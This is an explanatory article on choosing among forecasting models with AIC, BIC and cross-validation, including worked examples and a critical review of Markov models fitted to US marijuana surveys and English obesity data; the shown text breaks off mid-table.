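# Choosing among forecasting models with more parameters than data: information criteria, cross-validation and forecast stability

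## Forecasting models, overfitting and the five selection methods

A forecasting model is a formula that predicts future observations from past ones. Fitting the model means choosing values for its adjustable numbers, called parameters, that bring its output closest to the observed data. A straight-line trend has two parameters, a starting level and a slope. An autoregression, which predicts each value as a weighted sum of the values just before it, has one weight for each past value it uses. A forecaster usually has several candidate models and must choose one before the future values are known, a task called model selection. Five methods are in common use: Akaike's information criterion (AIC), the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), and leave-one-out, K-fold and time-series cross-validation.

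The five selection methods can pick different models from the same data. Much of the reason is how n, the number of observations, compares with p, the number of parameters a model estimates. Most of the theory behind the methods assumes that n is much larger than p, but many modern forecasting models are overparameterised, meaning that p is larger than n.

### Why the closest fit can forecast badly

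An invented series has ten yearly values: 12, 15, 14, 18, 17, 21, 20, 22, 25 and 24. The least-squares line, which minimises the sum of squared errors, rises by 1.38 a year. It misses every point slightly, with squared errors that add up to 12.07, and forecasts 26.4 for year 11. A polynomial of degree nine has ten coefficients, enough to pass through all ten points, so its squared errors add up to zero, but it forecasts 945 for year 11.

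The arithmetic behind 945 is correct, but the polynomial fits the year-to-year noise as closely as the trend, and its high powers grow rapidly past the last data point. Statisticians call this overfitting. It is usually much milder and harder to spot. For instance, adding a squared term to the line lowers the sum of squared errors from 12.07 to 11.80. An extra term can never make the least-squares fit worse, so a forecaster who goes by closeness of fit alone will always choose the largest model on the list.

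Efron (1986), in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, traced the problem to using the same data to fit the model and to check it. In linear regression, the mean squared error on the fitted data is, on average, lower than the error on new data by 2σ²/n for each coefficient, where σ² is the variance of the noise. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon call this gap the model's optimism. In the ten-year example, the line's mean squared error is 1.21 and the usual estimate of σ² is 1.51, so its two coefficients give an optimism of 0.60. A better estimate of the line's error on new data is therefore about 1.81.

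In *Model Selection Techniques*, Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018) simulated series from an autoregression that uses the previous three values, then fitted autoregressions of every order from 1 to 15. The error on the fitted data fell steadily as the order rose, at every sample size from 100 to 3,000. The error on fresh data was lowest at order 3 and rose after that.

### AIC and BIC: a penalty for each parameter

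Both information criteria start from the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a fitted model gives to the data it was fitted to. A higher value means a closer fit. When a model assumes normally distributed errors, as least squares implicitly does, minus twice the maximized log-likelihood equals n ln(RSS/n) plus a constant that is the same for every candidate, where n is the number of observations and RSS is the sum of squared errors.

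AIC also rests on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the information lost by using a model's probabilities in place of the true ones. It is the average, over actual outcomes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the model's. Suppose rain falls on half of all days. A model that puts the chance at 60% has a divergence of 0.02 per day, and one that puts it at 90% has a divergence of 0.51. The true probabilities are unknown in practice, but the term that depends only on them is the same for every candidate, so ranking models by divergence is equivalent to ranking them by their average log-likelihood on new data.

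The log-likelihood on the old data overstates that quantity, and Zhang, Yang and Ding, in *Information criteria for model selection*, derive by how much. Per observation, the fitted parameters score about p/2n better on their own data than the ideal parameters would, and about p/2n worse on fresh data. The gap is p/n. Multiplying by −2n puts it on the conventional scale and gives

$$\text{AIC} = 2p - 2\ell,$$

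where ℓ is the maximised log-likelihood and the lowest value wins. AIC is thus an estimate of predictive loss. The derivation assumes a large n and a candidate that contains the truth. For small samples many analysts use AICc, which adds 2p(p+1)/(n−p−1) to AIC.

BIC comes from a different question: given the data, which candidate is most probable? The answer requires the probability of the data under each model, averaged over all the parameter values the model allows. As n grows, the range of values that fit well narrows in proportion to 1/√n for each parameter, so a model with many parameters spreads more of its average over values that fit badly. On the same scale as AIC, that costs ln n per parameter:

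$$\text{BIC} = p \ln n - 2\ell.$$

The lowest value wins here too. The penalty is heavier than AIC's as soon as n reaches 8.

In the ten-year example the line has p = 3 (level, slope and noise variance) and the curve with a squared term has p = 4. Without the constant shared by both models, AIC is 7.88 for the line and 9.66 for the curve, and BIC is 8.79 and 10.87. The extra parameter improved the fit by only 0.23 on this scale but raised the penalty by 2 under AIC and 2.30 under BIC, so both criteria favour the line. If the two models were equally plausible beforehand, the line is now roughly 2.8 times as probable as the curve, which is e raised to half the BIC gap (1.04). With ten observations that figure is very approximate, since the formula drops terms that become negligible only in large samples.

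### Cross-validation on the same ten years

Cross-validation needs no penalty formula. It measures error directly, on observations that the fitting step never touched.

- **Leave-one-out:** omit one observation and refit the model to the rest. Predict the omitted value and record the error. Repeat for every observation and add up the errors.
- **K-fold:** split the observations, usually at random, into K groups. Omit one group, refit, and predict its members. Repeat for each group and add up the errors.
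- **Time-series:** fit the model to the data up to some date, the forecast origin. Forecast what follows. Move the origin forward and repeat.

For the ten years, with K = 5 and a first forecast origin at year 5, the splits are as follows.

| Round | Leave-one-out: test year (other nine train) | Five-fold: test years (other eight train) | Time-series: training years, then test year |
|---|---|---|---|
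| 1 | 1 | 3 and 8 | 1–5, then 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 and 6 | 1–6, then 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 and 10 | 1–7, then 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 and 7 | 1–8, then 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 and 9 | 1–9, then 10 |
| 6–10 | 6 to 10 in turn | | |

When year 7 is held out, leave-one-out fits the line to the other nine years and predicts 21.0, while the true value is 20. That fit uses years 8, 9 and 10, which a forecaster at year 6 could not have had. Time-series cross-validation fits the line only to years 1 to 6 and predicts 21.7. So leave-one-out and K-fold measure how well a model recovers a missing value from the data before and after it, while time-series cross-validation measures how well it forecasts.

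The distinction matters most when neighbouring values are strongly correlated. In *Cross-sectional Markov model for trend analysis of observed discrete distributions*, Werpachowska and Werpachowski (2015) use all five methods on models of population surveys and warn that leave-one-out and K-fold cross-validation may fail as tests of forecasting ability in this case.

If the forecaster tests at only one date, an outlier or a sudden shift in level can make a poor model look best (Svetunkov, 2025, *Rolling Origin*). Using several origins also reduces this risk. The forecaster must also choose a horizon, which is how far past the origin each forecast reaches. The table uses one year.

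The totals for the two candidates are these.

| | Line | Line plus squared term |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on the fitted data | 12.07 | 11.80 |
| AIC | 7.88 | 9.66 |
| BIC | 8.79 | 10.87 |
| Leave-one-out squared error | 18.65 | 23.28 |
| Five-fold squared error | 17.05 | 28.66 |
| Time-series squared error (five forecasts) | 11.03 | 26.17 |

All five methods favour the line, and only the error on the fitted data favours the curve. The leave-one-out total is 1.87 per year, close to the 1.81 from the optimism formula. The five-fold totals depend on how the years were randomly grouped. Time-series cross-validation separates the candidates most sharply, mainly because of its first round, which fits the curve's three coefficients to only five points. The curve's forecast for year 6 is 17.6, but the true value is 21.

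### How the methods line up in large samples

Stone (1977), in *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion*, showed that leave-one-out cross-validation and AIC rank models alike as n grows. Stone scored each omitted observation by the logarithm of its predicted probability, fitted by maximum likelihood, and assumed that the data are a random sample and that the model is true. Under these conditions, omitting points one at a time produces a correction of exactly p, as in AIC.

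Leaving out more data at a time in cross-validation acts like a heavier penalty on parameters. Ding and colleagues explain that, under some assumptions, leaving out v of n observations at a time behaves in large samples like a penalty of n/(n−v) + 1 per parameter. With v = 1, the penalty is almost exactly 2, the same as AIC's. Leaving out a tenth of the data, as 10-fold cross-validation does, gives 2.11, and leaving out half gives 3. To match BIC's penalty of ln n, v has to equal n[1 − 1/(ln n − 1)], a formula that also appears in *Selecting predictors*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook. That is about 72 observations when n is 100 and 831 when n is 1,000.

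The share of data left out keeps rising towards the whole sample, which fits a 1993 result by Shao. He proved that leave-one-out cross-validation can keep choosing needlessly large models however much data arrives, and that leaving out a share of the data that tends to one corrects this. The choice of first forecast origin has a similar effect in time-series cross-validation. Adding up one-step squared errors behaves like BIC if the first origin is as early as possible, and like AIC if it is so late that almost all the data train the model.

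All these results assume many observations per parameter. Ding and colleagues compare AIC and BIC only where there are more observations than parameters, and note that proofs for the classical methods often require the number of parameters to be small even relative to the square root of the number of observations. For 100 observations, that means well under ten parameters. Shao (1997), in *An Asymptotic Theory for Linear Model Selection*, assumes that a matrix built from the predictors has an inverse, which is impossible when a regression has more coefficients than observations. These theorems therefore don't guarantee that AIC still tracks leave-one-out cross-validation for an overparameterised model, and the penalties can also fail there.

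### Finding the true model and forecasting well

AIC and BIC disagree even with plentiful data because they suit different aims. A selection method is consistent if the probability that it picks the best candidate approaches one as n grows. If any candidates are correct, the best is the smallest correct one. A method is efficient if, in the long run, the model it picks forecasts about as well as any other candidate. A geneticist deciding which genes deserve an expensive follow-up study needs a consistent method, but an efficient one is enough for someone who only wants next year's figure.

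AIC is not consistent. When one useless parameter is added to a correct model, twice the gain in log-likelihood follows, in large samples, a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. AIC selects the larger model when this statistic exceeds 2, which happens about 16% of the time, however large n becomes. BIC selects it only when the statistic exceeds ln n, which happens about 3% of the time at n = 100 and 0.9% at n = 1,000. But when no candidate is exactly right, the best approximation usually gains parameters as data accumulate, and BIC adds them too slowly because of its heavier penalty.

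Ding and colleagues compared AIC and BIC on series of 500 observations. They scored each choice by its efficiency, which is the smallest avoidable forecast error among the candidate models divided by the avoidable error of the chosen model, so 1 is perfect. When the data came from an autoregression of order 3, BIC averaged 0.99 and AIC 0.78. When the data came from a moving-average process, which no autoregression of finite order reproduces exactly, AIC averaged 0.77 and BIC 0.56.

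Zhang and colleagues cite a 2005 proof that a consistent method cannot also achieve the best possible rate of improvement in the worst case. Consistency needs a penalty that grows without limit, whereas the worst-case guarantee needs a bounded one. *Selecting predictors* recommends AICc, AIC or cross-validation for forecasting, on the grounds that a true model rarely exists and would not necessarily forecast best if it did.

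Ding and colleagues' third simulation gives some support to the second half of that advice. The data came from an autoregression of order 10, which was among the candidate models. With 2,000 observations or more, order 10 forecast best. With 100 or 500, a different order did, because the error from estimating so many weights on so little data outweighed the benefit of using the correct model.

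## A case in which the methods disagree: 127 parameters fitted to 39 surveys

In the ten-year example, all five methods favoured the same model. Werpachowska and Werpachowski report a case in which the five methods picked four different models, with 3, 15, 31 and 127 parameters. The models were fitted to only 39 yearly surveys of marijuana use among American 12th-graders, who are in their last year of school.

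### How the model works

Nearly all the candidates are versions of a Markov model, which moves a population between categories, here users and non-users, in yearly steps. Suppose that 5% of non-users start each year and 20% of users stop (both numbers are invented). If 30% of students use the drug now, next year's share is 80% of 30 plus 5% of 70, or 27.5%. The year after, it is 25.6%. The share keeps falling towards the model's steady state of 20%, where as many people start as stop. The grid of yearly probabilities is called the transition matrix.

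This simplest version has three parameters: the two probabilities and the share of users in the first year. It has no memory, because next year's category depends only on this year's. In a model with a memory of m years, next year's category also depends on the m years before this one. With two categories there are then 2^(m+1) possible histories. Each history has its own probability of use next year. The starting shares of the histories add another 2^(m+1) − 1 parameters, one fewer than the number of histories because the shares must sum to one. The total is

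$$p = 2^{m+2} - 1,$$

which is 3 with no memory, 31 with three years of memory and 127 with five.

The survey questions a new class of 12th-graders each year, so the data don't follow any person over time. Werpachowska and Werpachowski choose the parameters that maximise the log-likelihood of the yearly shares alone, which is equivalent to minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the observed and fitted shares, with each survey weighted by its size. The yearly shares do not always determine the transition matrix. If exactly half the population used the drug every year, a model in which nobody ever switches would fit perfectly, and so would one in which everybody has a 50% chance of using it each year, regardless of past use.

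One candidate, logistic regression, is outside the Markov family. In this model, the logarithm of the ratio of users to non-users changes by the same amount every year, so there are two parameters here, a starting level and a slope. Unless the slope is zero, the predicted share of one category eventually approaches 100%.

### Five scores for marijuana use

The surveys come from Monitoring the Future, a University of Michigan project that began in 1975. Werpachowska and Werpachowski count 39 surveys averaging about 15,000 students, but date them 1975–2011, which is only 37 years. The latest version of their paper, from June 2017, has the same mismatch. The end date is probably the mistake, because the published AIC and BIC scores imply a total of about 584,000 students, which matches the reported average for 39 surveys but would give 15,800 a survey for 37. An unbroken run of 39 would end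 in 2013.

The table shows how far each model's score is from the best score under each method, so a zero marks the model that the method selects.

| Model | p | AIC | BIC | Leave-one-out | Five-fold | Time-series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2 | 7,818 | 6,638 | 2,854 | 1,200 | 3,424 |
| Markov, no memory | 3 | 4,723 | 3,553 | 1,422 | 0 | 1,366 |
| Markov, 1 year | 7 | 3,797 | 2,664 | 6,866 | 53,538 | 1,062 |
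| Markov, 2 years | 15 | 1,972 | 915 | 0 | 15,292 | 320 |
| Markov, 3 years | 31 | 1,754 | 847 | 223 | 7,526 | 0 |
| Markov, 4 years | 63 | 729 | 125 | 4,243 | 15,149 | 2,712 |
| Markov, 5 years | 127 | 0 | 0 | not run | not run | 1,533 |

The five-fold figures are averages over 300 random splits. Time-series cross-validation starts from the first two surveys and always forecasts one year ahead. Werpachowska and Werpachowski did not run leave-one-out or five-fold cross-validation on the largest model because it took too much computation.

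Longer memory brings the fitted curve closer to the data. When roughly a fifth to a quarter of students are users, the published fitting errors correspond to a typical miss of about 4 percentage points with no memory, 2.5 with three years of memory and 0.8 with five. The 127-parameter model has more than three parameters for every yearly share, but it still doesn't fit exactly, because its probabilities must stay between 0 and 1 and each year's share has to follow from the earlier ones.

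Whether this model is overparameterised depends on what counts as an observation. If the observations are the 39 yearly shares, the models with 63 and 127 parameters are both overparameterised. But the log-likelihood is a sum over individual students, and the n in this study's BIC is the number of students. Werpachowska and Werpachowski also use a less common form of BIC, which subtracts p ln 2π from the usual formula. This lowers the penalty per parameter from 13.3 points to 11.4. Under the usual formula, the 127-parameter model's lead over the 63-parameter model would shrink from 125 points to about 7. They quote a rule of thumb that a BIC gap above 10 is strong evidence, so the BIC evidence for the largest model is less firm than the table suggests, though the model's 729-point lead under AIC is not in doubt.

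### Why the authors settled on 31 parameters

Werpachowska and Werpachowski advise caution about the model that AIC and BIC choose, because it has more parameters than there are yearly shares to fit. They attribute the choice to the log-likelihood, which dominates both criteria when the trend is complicated. With so many students, a slightly closer fit improves both criteria by hundreds of points. They consider cross-validation more reliable here.

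The three forms of cross-validation disagree too, but the model with 31 parameters does fairly well in each. It comes first in time-series cross-validation and second in leave-one-out, where the 15-parameter model beats it by 223 points. In five-fold cross-validation it has the lowest error of the models with any memory. Werpachowska and Werpachowski rank the 15-parameter model second overall because it comes second in time-series cross-validation. They also ask that a model's extrapolations behave reasonably and stably. All the Markov versions pass, since their extrapolations level off at about the same place.

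The five-fold cross-validation results fit this account least well. The 31-parameter model scores 7,526 points worse than the one with no memory, and also worse than logistic regression. Werpachowska and Werpachowski apply their 10-point rule of thumb to the cross-validation scores too, so by their own standard this is overwhelming evidence against the model they chose. They discount it because they consider five-fold cross-validation insensitive to the details of the trend.

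There may be a better reason to discount the five-fold ranking. The Kullback-Leibler divergence has no upper limit, and scores this large imply that each survey's error is multiplied by the number of students. Suppose one refit predicts that 0.1% of students use marijuana in a year when 20% of 15,000 do. That single miss adds about 13,000 points. A few such refits could therefore produce the 7-parameter model's score of 53,538. That score otherwise looks strange, since the 3-parameter model scores best and the 15-parameter model also scores far better than the 7-parameter model. If so, the ranking mostly reflects which models occasionally fail badly when about eight surveys are missing, and much less how accurate they usually are.

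In the time-series test, the 31-parameter model had the lowest total error across 37 forecasts, even though it had more parameters than training surveys in 29 of them. But each forecast reached only a year ahead, so this is weak evidence about where marijuana use will settle in the long run.

### The same methods on other data

Werpachowska and Werpachowski repeated the comparison on artificial data, on surveys of body weight in England and on a long-running study of one American generation. These data have three categories, so the Markov model has 8 parameters with no memory, 26 with a memory of one step and 80 with two. The entries below give the number of parameters in the model each method selects. The model with 4 parameters is logistic regression.

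| Data | AIC | BIC | Leave-one-out | Five-fold | Time-series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, individual histories | 26 | 26 | not run | 26 | 26 |
| Artificial, totals at each step | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| English body weight | 26 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| American generation, totals in each round | 26 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| American generation, individual histories | 80 | 80 | not run | 80 | 26 |

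Werpachowska and Werpachowski simulated 1,000 people for 30 steps using the 26-parameter model, which has a memory of one step, so the correct model is known. Given everyone's full history, all four methods they ran selected that model. AIC put it 96 points ahead of the 80-parameter model and 5,106 ahead of the 8-parameter one. The fitted transition probabilities were all within 0.06 of the true ones.

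They then discarded the histories and kept only the number of people in each category at each step. All five methods now selected the 8-parameter model, even though it has no memory and the process that produced the data does. The totals had lost most of the traces of memory, so the extra 18 parameters had little to describe. The two models' AIC scores differed by only one point, while their BIC and cross-validation scores differed by between 38 and 546.

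This applies to the marijuana surveys, which are also totals. A model with three years of memory made the best one-year forecasts, but that is weak evidence that any person's drug use depends on the previous three years, especially since each survey questions a different class.

The English body-weight data come from 20 rounds of the Health Survey for England, dated 1993 to 2013, with between 3,851 and 15,303 adults in each. Adults are classed by body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) as normal weight up to 25, overweight from 25 to 30, and obese above 30. The 26-parameter model is best only on AIC, where it leads by 21 points. It is behind the best model by 130 points on BIC, 814 on leave-one-out cross-validation, 14,638 on five-fold and 42 on time-series cross-validation. Werpachowska and Werpachowski treat AIC's choice as overfitting, partly because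 they expected a simple trend and partly because the fitted curve visibly follows the noise.

The 8-parameter model has two versions, one of which adds a penalty on jumps of two categories in a single year, such as from obese to normal weight. The two versions score almost equally well and give similar forecasts, but they describe very different populations. Without the penalty, 4.8% of obese adults and no overweight adults move to normal weight each year. With it, 0.4% of obese adults and 7.2% of overweight adults do. The second version is far more believable, but the survey totals barely distinguish the two, so a good forecast score doesn't guarantee that the mechanism inside the model is right.

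The US National Longitudinal Survey of Youth followed 12,686 people born between 1957 and 1965. Werpachowska and Werpachowski use seven rounds of interviews from 1981 to 2012, with a 21-year gap in the middle. Reduced to totals, those rounds give 14 independent numbers, but AIC selects a model with 26 parameters.

Leave-one-out and five-fold cross-validation select logistic regression, which forecasts that everyone in the generation eventually becomes obese. Obesity was rising fastest, and the model's formula takes the fastest-rising category to 100%, whatever later data would show. BIC and time-series cross-validation select the 8-parameter Markov model, which forecasts that 63% of the same generation will be obese in the long run and 37% overweight. When the data include individual histories, Werpachowska and Werpachowski prefer the 80-parameter model, which forecasts 80% obese, 17% overweight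 and 3% at normal weight.

Their choice of the 80-parameter model also meant overruling time-series cross-validation, on which it scored 8,573 points worse than the 26-parameter version. They argue, plausibly, that the long gap between interviews distorts the score for models with long memory. But in the marijuana case they relied on time-series cross-validation and discounted five-fold, and here they do the reverse. Both decisions have reasons, but neither follows from the scores alone, and someone with the same tables and a different view of the data could reasonably have chosen otherwise.

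### How the forecasts fared

All the Markov versions of the marijuana model level off at around 20% of 12th-graders, whatever their memory. Logistic regression falls quickly towards zero.

The later surveys allow a rough check. Miech, Patrick and colleagues (2026), in *National Survey Results on Drug Use, 1975–2025*, give the shares of 12th-graders who used any illicit drug, and any illicit drug other than marijuana, in the past month. The first figure is an upper bound on past-month marijuana use. The first minus the second is a lower bound, because students who used an illicit drug but none other than marijuana must have used marijuana.

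| Year | Any illicit drug | Any except marijuana | Possible range for marijuana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 25.2% | 8.2% | 17.0–25.2% |
| 2019 | 23.7% | 5.2% | 18.5–23.7% |
| 2021 | 20.6% | 2.9% | 17.7–20.6% |
| 2022 | 21.6% | 3.6% | 18.0–21.6% |
| 2023 | 19.8% | 3.4% | 16.4–19.8% |

The true figures are probably nearer the top of each range, since many people who use other drugs also use marijuana. A forecast of 20% was therefore close for about a decade and slightly too high by 2023. It has probably become less accurate since. For 8th, 10th and 12th grades combined, Miech and colleagues report past-month use of 15.6% in 2019, 11.0% in 2023 and 10.1% in 2025. If use among 12th-graders changed in line with the combined figure after 2023, between 15% and 18% of them were using marijuana in 2025.

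Much of the forecast error dates from the pandemic. The survey's 2024 report, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Marijuana Use Prevalence and Trends Among Youth in the US*, describes about ten years without a systematic trend, then a sharp drop between 2020 and 2021 that did not reverse. Werpachowska and Werpachowski computed their 95% intervals by redrawing each survey's sample at random and refitting the model, which accounts for sampling error but not for events like a pandemic.

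This is a decent result for the Markov model, but it does little to show which selection method was right. The 3-parameter model from five-fold cross-validation and the 127-parameter model from AIC and BIC have nearly the same long-run forecast as the 31-parameter model that the authors preferred. The outcome counts heavily against logistic regression, but none of the five methods had selected it for these data. Because use barely changed for a decade, assuming that next year would look like this year would also have worked well until 2021.

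The English obesity forecast was a harder test, because obesity was still rising. The 8-parameter model with the penalty has a steady state of 31% obese. In 2015 Werpachowska and Werpachowski put the current figure at 28%, and applying their transition matrix year by year from there gives about 29% for 2024. The Health Survey for England's *Adults’ overweight and obesity* gives 30% for 2024, with a 95% interval of 28.4% to 31.5%. The forecast falls inside that interval, and an assumption of no change since 2015 falls just below it. The comparison makes the forecast look slightly better than it should, because the official figure includes people aged 16 and 17, whom the model leaves out, and obesity is least common among the young.

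The slowdown that the model implies has also at least partly happened. Obesity rose from 15% in 1993 to 25% in 2008, then took another 16 years to reach 30%. This is evidence against logistic regression, which predicts much faster growth. It does not show that AIC was wrong to select the 26-parameter model, because that model has a similar steady state.

Whether obesity will stop near 31% is still open. The survey's figures were 28% in 2019 and 29% in 2022, according to Clinical Services Journal's *One in eight toddlers and primary school aged children obese*. A rise from 28% to 30% in the five years to 2024 is about three times what the model implies for that period. Rounding and sampling error could explain most of the difference. If they do not, obesity will pass the model's steady state before 2030.

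## Why AIC and BIC can favour the most flexible model

AIC and BIC both ranked the 127-parameter model first for 39 surveys of marijuana use, even though AIC adds a penalty of 2 for each parameter and BIC adds ln n. These penalties are approximations that work well for a small model and a long series, but the conditions they rely on often do not hold for the models forecasters now compare.

### Where the 2 in AIC comes from

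Hansen (2010), in *A Winner's Curse for Econometric Models*, derives the 2 from an example with one parameter. Take n independent observations with an unknown mean μ and a noise variance of 1, and estimate μ by the sample average x̄. Apart from a constant, minus twice the log-likelihood is then the sum of squared distances from x̄. On the data used for the fit, this sum is

$$\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 = \sum (x_i-\mu)^2 - Z_1^2, \qquad Z_1=\sqrt{n}\,(\bar{x}-\mu).$$

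Z₁ is a standard normal variable, so its square averages 1. On a fresh sample y of the same size the sum is

$$\sum (y_i-\bar{x})^2 = \sum (y_i-\mu)^2 + Z_1^2 - 2Z_1Z_2,$$

where Z₂ is the fresh sample's counterpart of Z₁. The product Z₁Z₂ averages zero because the samples are independent. So the estimate does better than the true mean by 1, on average, on the old data, and worse by 1 on the new data. The gap is 2, which is AIC's penalty for one parameter.

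Zhang and colleagues set out the general proof, which works the same way. Near its peak, the log-likelihood of almost any well-behaved model is roughly quadratic in the parameters. The single square Z₁² then becomes a sum of p squares, each averaging 1, and the gap becomes 2p. The quadratic approximation is accurate only if the estimates are close to their ideal values, which requires many observations per parameter.

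### Where the ln n in BIC comes from

In the same one-parameter example, BIC needs the likelihood averaged over every value that μ might take. The likelihood falls away on either side of x̄ like a normal curve of width 1/√n. The average is therefore close to the peak likelihood times √(2π/n) times the prior density at x̄, meaning the plausibility that the model gave to that value before the data arrived. On the usual scale of minus twice the logarithm, the cost of the parameter is

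$$\ln n - \ln 2\pi - 2\ln(\text{prior density at } \bar{x}).$$

Statisticians call this step the Laplace approximation. BIC keeps only ln n, because the other two terms do not grow with the sample. They cancel exactly if the prior is a normal curve centred on the estimate and as wide as the scatter of a single observation, so BIC in effect assumes a prior with about as much information as one observation. With a much vaguer prior, the true Bayesian penalty is larger than BIC's. Werpachowska and Werpachowski kept the ln 2π term in their version of BIC.

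### What both derivations assume

- **Many observations per parameter.** The proofs fix p and let n grow.
- **Identifiable parameters.** The data must single out one best value for each parameter, or the log-likelihood has a ridge where the proofs need a peak.
- **Independent errors.** Each observation must bring new evidence. The series itself may be correlated, provided that the model predicts each value from the earlier ones and only the leftover errors are independent.
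- **The right noise model.** The assumed distribution must match the real scatter, including its size.
- **A short list of candidates.** The penalty corrects the average optimism of one model chosen in advance, not the optimism of the best of many.

AIC can select the wrong model when there are too few observations, even if the models are very simple. *Information-based inference for singular models and finite sample sizes* (2015) compares a normal distribution with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, on data that came from the Laplace. AIC selected the Laplace with samples of 100, but with samples of five it selected the normal by a wide margin, although the Laplace was correct and predicted better. The normal model could overfit more than its parameter count implied.

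### When the estimated noise shrinks to zero

With normally distributed errors, the fit term in AIC and BIC is n ln(RSS/n), where RSS is the sum of squared errors. As a model approaches an exact fit, RSS approaches zero and the fit term falls without limit. The penalty is proportional to p and stays finite, so AIC and BIC also fall without limit. The degree-nine polynomial that forecast 945 in the ten-year example has an AIC and a BIC of minus infinity. The straight line had the lowest AIC and BIC only because the polynomial was not among the candidates.

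The problem starts well before the model fits the data exactly. Suppose a forecaster regresses 20 observations of pure noise on q unrelated predictors. The model has p = q + 1 parameters, counting the noise variance. RSS divided by the true variance follows a chi-squared distribution with 20 − q degrees of freedom, so the expected values of AIC and BIC can be calculated exactly.

| Useless predictors (q) | Average AIC | Average BIC | Average AICc |
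|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 6.1 | 17.0 | 39.1 |
| 15 | 0.0 | 15.9 | 181.3 |
| 18 | −19.6 | −0.7 | infinite |
| 19 | −45.3 | −25.4 | −885.3 |

The correct model has q = 0. Average AIC rises, as it should, up to about nine predictors, then starts to fall, and from q = 15 it is below the value for the correct model. Average BIC falls below that value from q = 18. With 19 useless predictors, both criteria strongly favour a model whose squared errors on fresh data, at the same predictor values, are nearly twice those of the correct one.

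Adding a useless predictor to a model with q parameters removes, on average, a share 1/(n − q) of the remaining RSS, which lowers n ln(RSS/n) by about n/(n − q). Once q passes about half of n, this reduction exceeds AIC's penalty of 2, so AIC starts to fall as useless predictors are added. The same happens with BIC, but at a larger q because its penalty is heavier.

AICc exists to fix this. *Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models* (2025) credits the correction to Sugiura, who published it in 1978 and who replaced the large-sample approximation with an exact average for normal errors. The error on fresh data is divided by the estimated variance, and the average of one over that estimate is proportional to 1/(n − q − 2). Carrying this through gives a total penalty of

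$$\frac{2pn}{n-p-1},$$

which equals AIC's 2p plus the usual AICc term. At q = 10 the average gap between old and fresh data is really 55, while AIC subtracts only 22.

Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, argue that people who accuse AIC of overfitting have often failed to use AICc, which they recommend whenever n is less than about 40 times the p of the largest candidate. The table supports this for q up to 17, where AICc rises steeply and never favours the larger models. But the denominator of the correction is zero at q = 18 and −1 at q = 19, where the correction subtracts 840 points instead of adding a penalty. The true average gap is infinite in both cases. The formula has no meaning once p reaches n − 1, and software that computes it anyway will return the worst model on the list.

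Knowing the noise variance in advance would also remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues give the version of AIC for that case, RSS + 2pσ². In the example, it rises by σ² with each useless predictor until the fit is exact. Forecasters rarely know σ², though, and the standard estimate uses the errors of the largest candidate, which can all be zero if that candidate is overparameterised. Criteria designed for exact fits therefore measure complexity in other ways.

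### When the sample size is on the wrong scale

The marijuana models cannot fail in this way. They predict the probability that a student is a user, and no probability exceeds 1, so even an exact fit has a finite log-likelihood. Their problem is the sample size, because each of the roughly 580,000 respondents enters the log-likelihood as a separate piece of evidence.

In a survey of 15,000 students, 20% of them users, the sampling error in the yearly share is only about a third of a percentage point. Correcting a miss of 1.1 percentage points in a single year improves the fit term by about 11.4, which equals BIC's penalty for one parameter. Under AIC, correcting a miss of half a point is enough to offset the penalty. The simpler Markov models miss by several points in a typical year, so almost any parameter that helps them follow the rises and falls in the series will lower both criteria.

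AIC's penalty on the largest model, which has 127 parameters, is probably too heavy rather than too light. If a model reproduced all 39 yearly shares exactly, it would fit fresh data worse than the old data by about 78 points on average, or 2 per share, however many parameters it had. AIC penalizes the largest model by 254 points and still ranks it first by 729.

AIC estimates how well a model would predict fresh data from the same source as the old data, which here means new samples of students from the same 39 years. If someone could go back and question another 15,000 students in each of those years, the 127-parameter model that AIC chose would very likely predict their answers best. But a forecaster wants to predict years outside the data, where the details that the model copied may never recur, and AIC's penalty doesn't account for this.

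#### Overdispersion and quasi-AIC

The scale can also be wrong because the respondents are not independent. Colorado State University's lecture notes *Overdispersion or Extra Binomial Variation* (2017) give the example of a mated pair of birds. If the two live or die together, a sample of two gives only as much information as a sample of one. The data then vary more than the model's sampling noise allows, which is called overdispersion. Survey respondents from the same school would have a similar effect. The parameter estimates usually remain sound, but the log-likelihood exaggerates every difference between models, and an uncorrected AIC tends to favour models that are too complex.

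The standard remedy is quasi-AIC. Lebreton, Burnham and colleagues (1992), in *Modeling Survival and Testing Biological Hypotheses Using Marked Animals*, introduced it for studies that track tagged animals. It divides the fit term by a dispersion factor ĉ:

$$\text{QAIC} = 2p - \frac{2\ell}{\hat{c}}.$$

The analyst calculates the factor from the most general candidate, dividing a chi-squared measure of that model's misfit by the residual degrees of freedom (the number of observations minus the number of fitted parameters). If the misfit is only sampling noise, the factor is near 1. Colorado State University expects values between 1 and 4 and advises correcting only if the factor is at least about 1.3 and there is a biological reason to suspect dependence. *Listening for extinction*, a study of northern spotted owls, used 1.26.

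Such corrections help when the scatter really is excess noise. *Bayesian Variable Selection with the Quasi-Posterior* (2026) tested a related method on simulated overdispersed counts. The method, which models the extra variance directly, selected predictors more accurately than a standard Poisson model, a negative binomial model or a lasso (a regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero), and its advantage was largest in small samples.

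The usual recipe fails at the first step for the marijuana surveys, because the most general model has 127 parameters and there are 39 yearly shares, which leaves −88 residual degrees of freedom. The factor has to come from a smaller model, and it depends heavily on which one. The misfit of the 15-parameter model gives a factor of 100, and that of the 31-parameter model gives 269. As an illustration, the table below reworks the published fitting errors with these two factors and with 4, the top of the usual range. Werpachowska and Werpachowski did not make this calculation. Zero marks the selected model.

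| p | AIC (factor 1) | Factor 4 | Factor 100 | Factor 269 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,818 | 1,767 | 32.7 | 9.5 |
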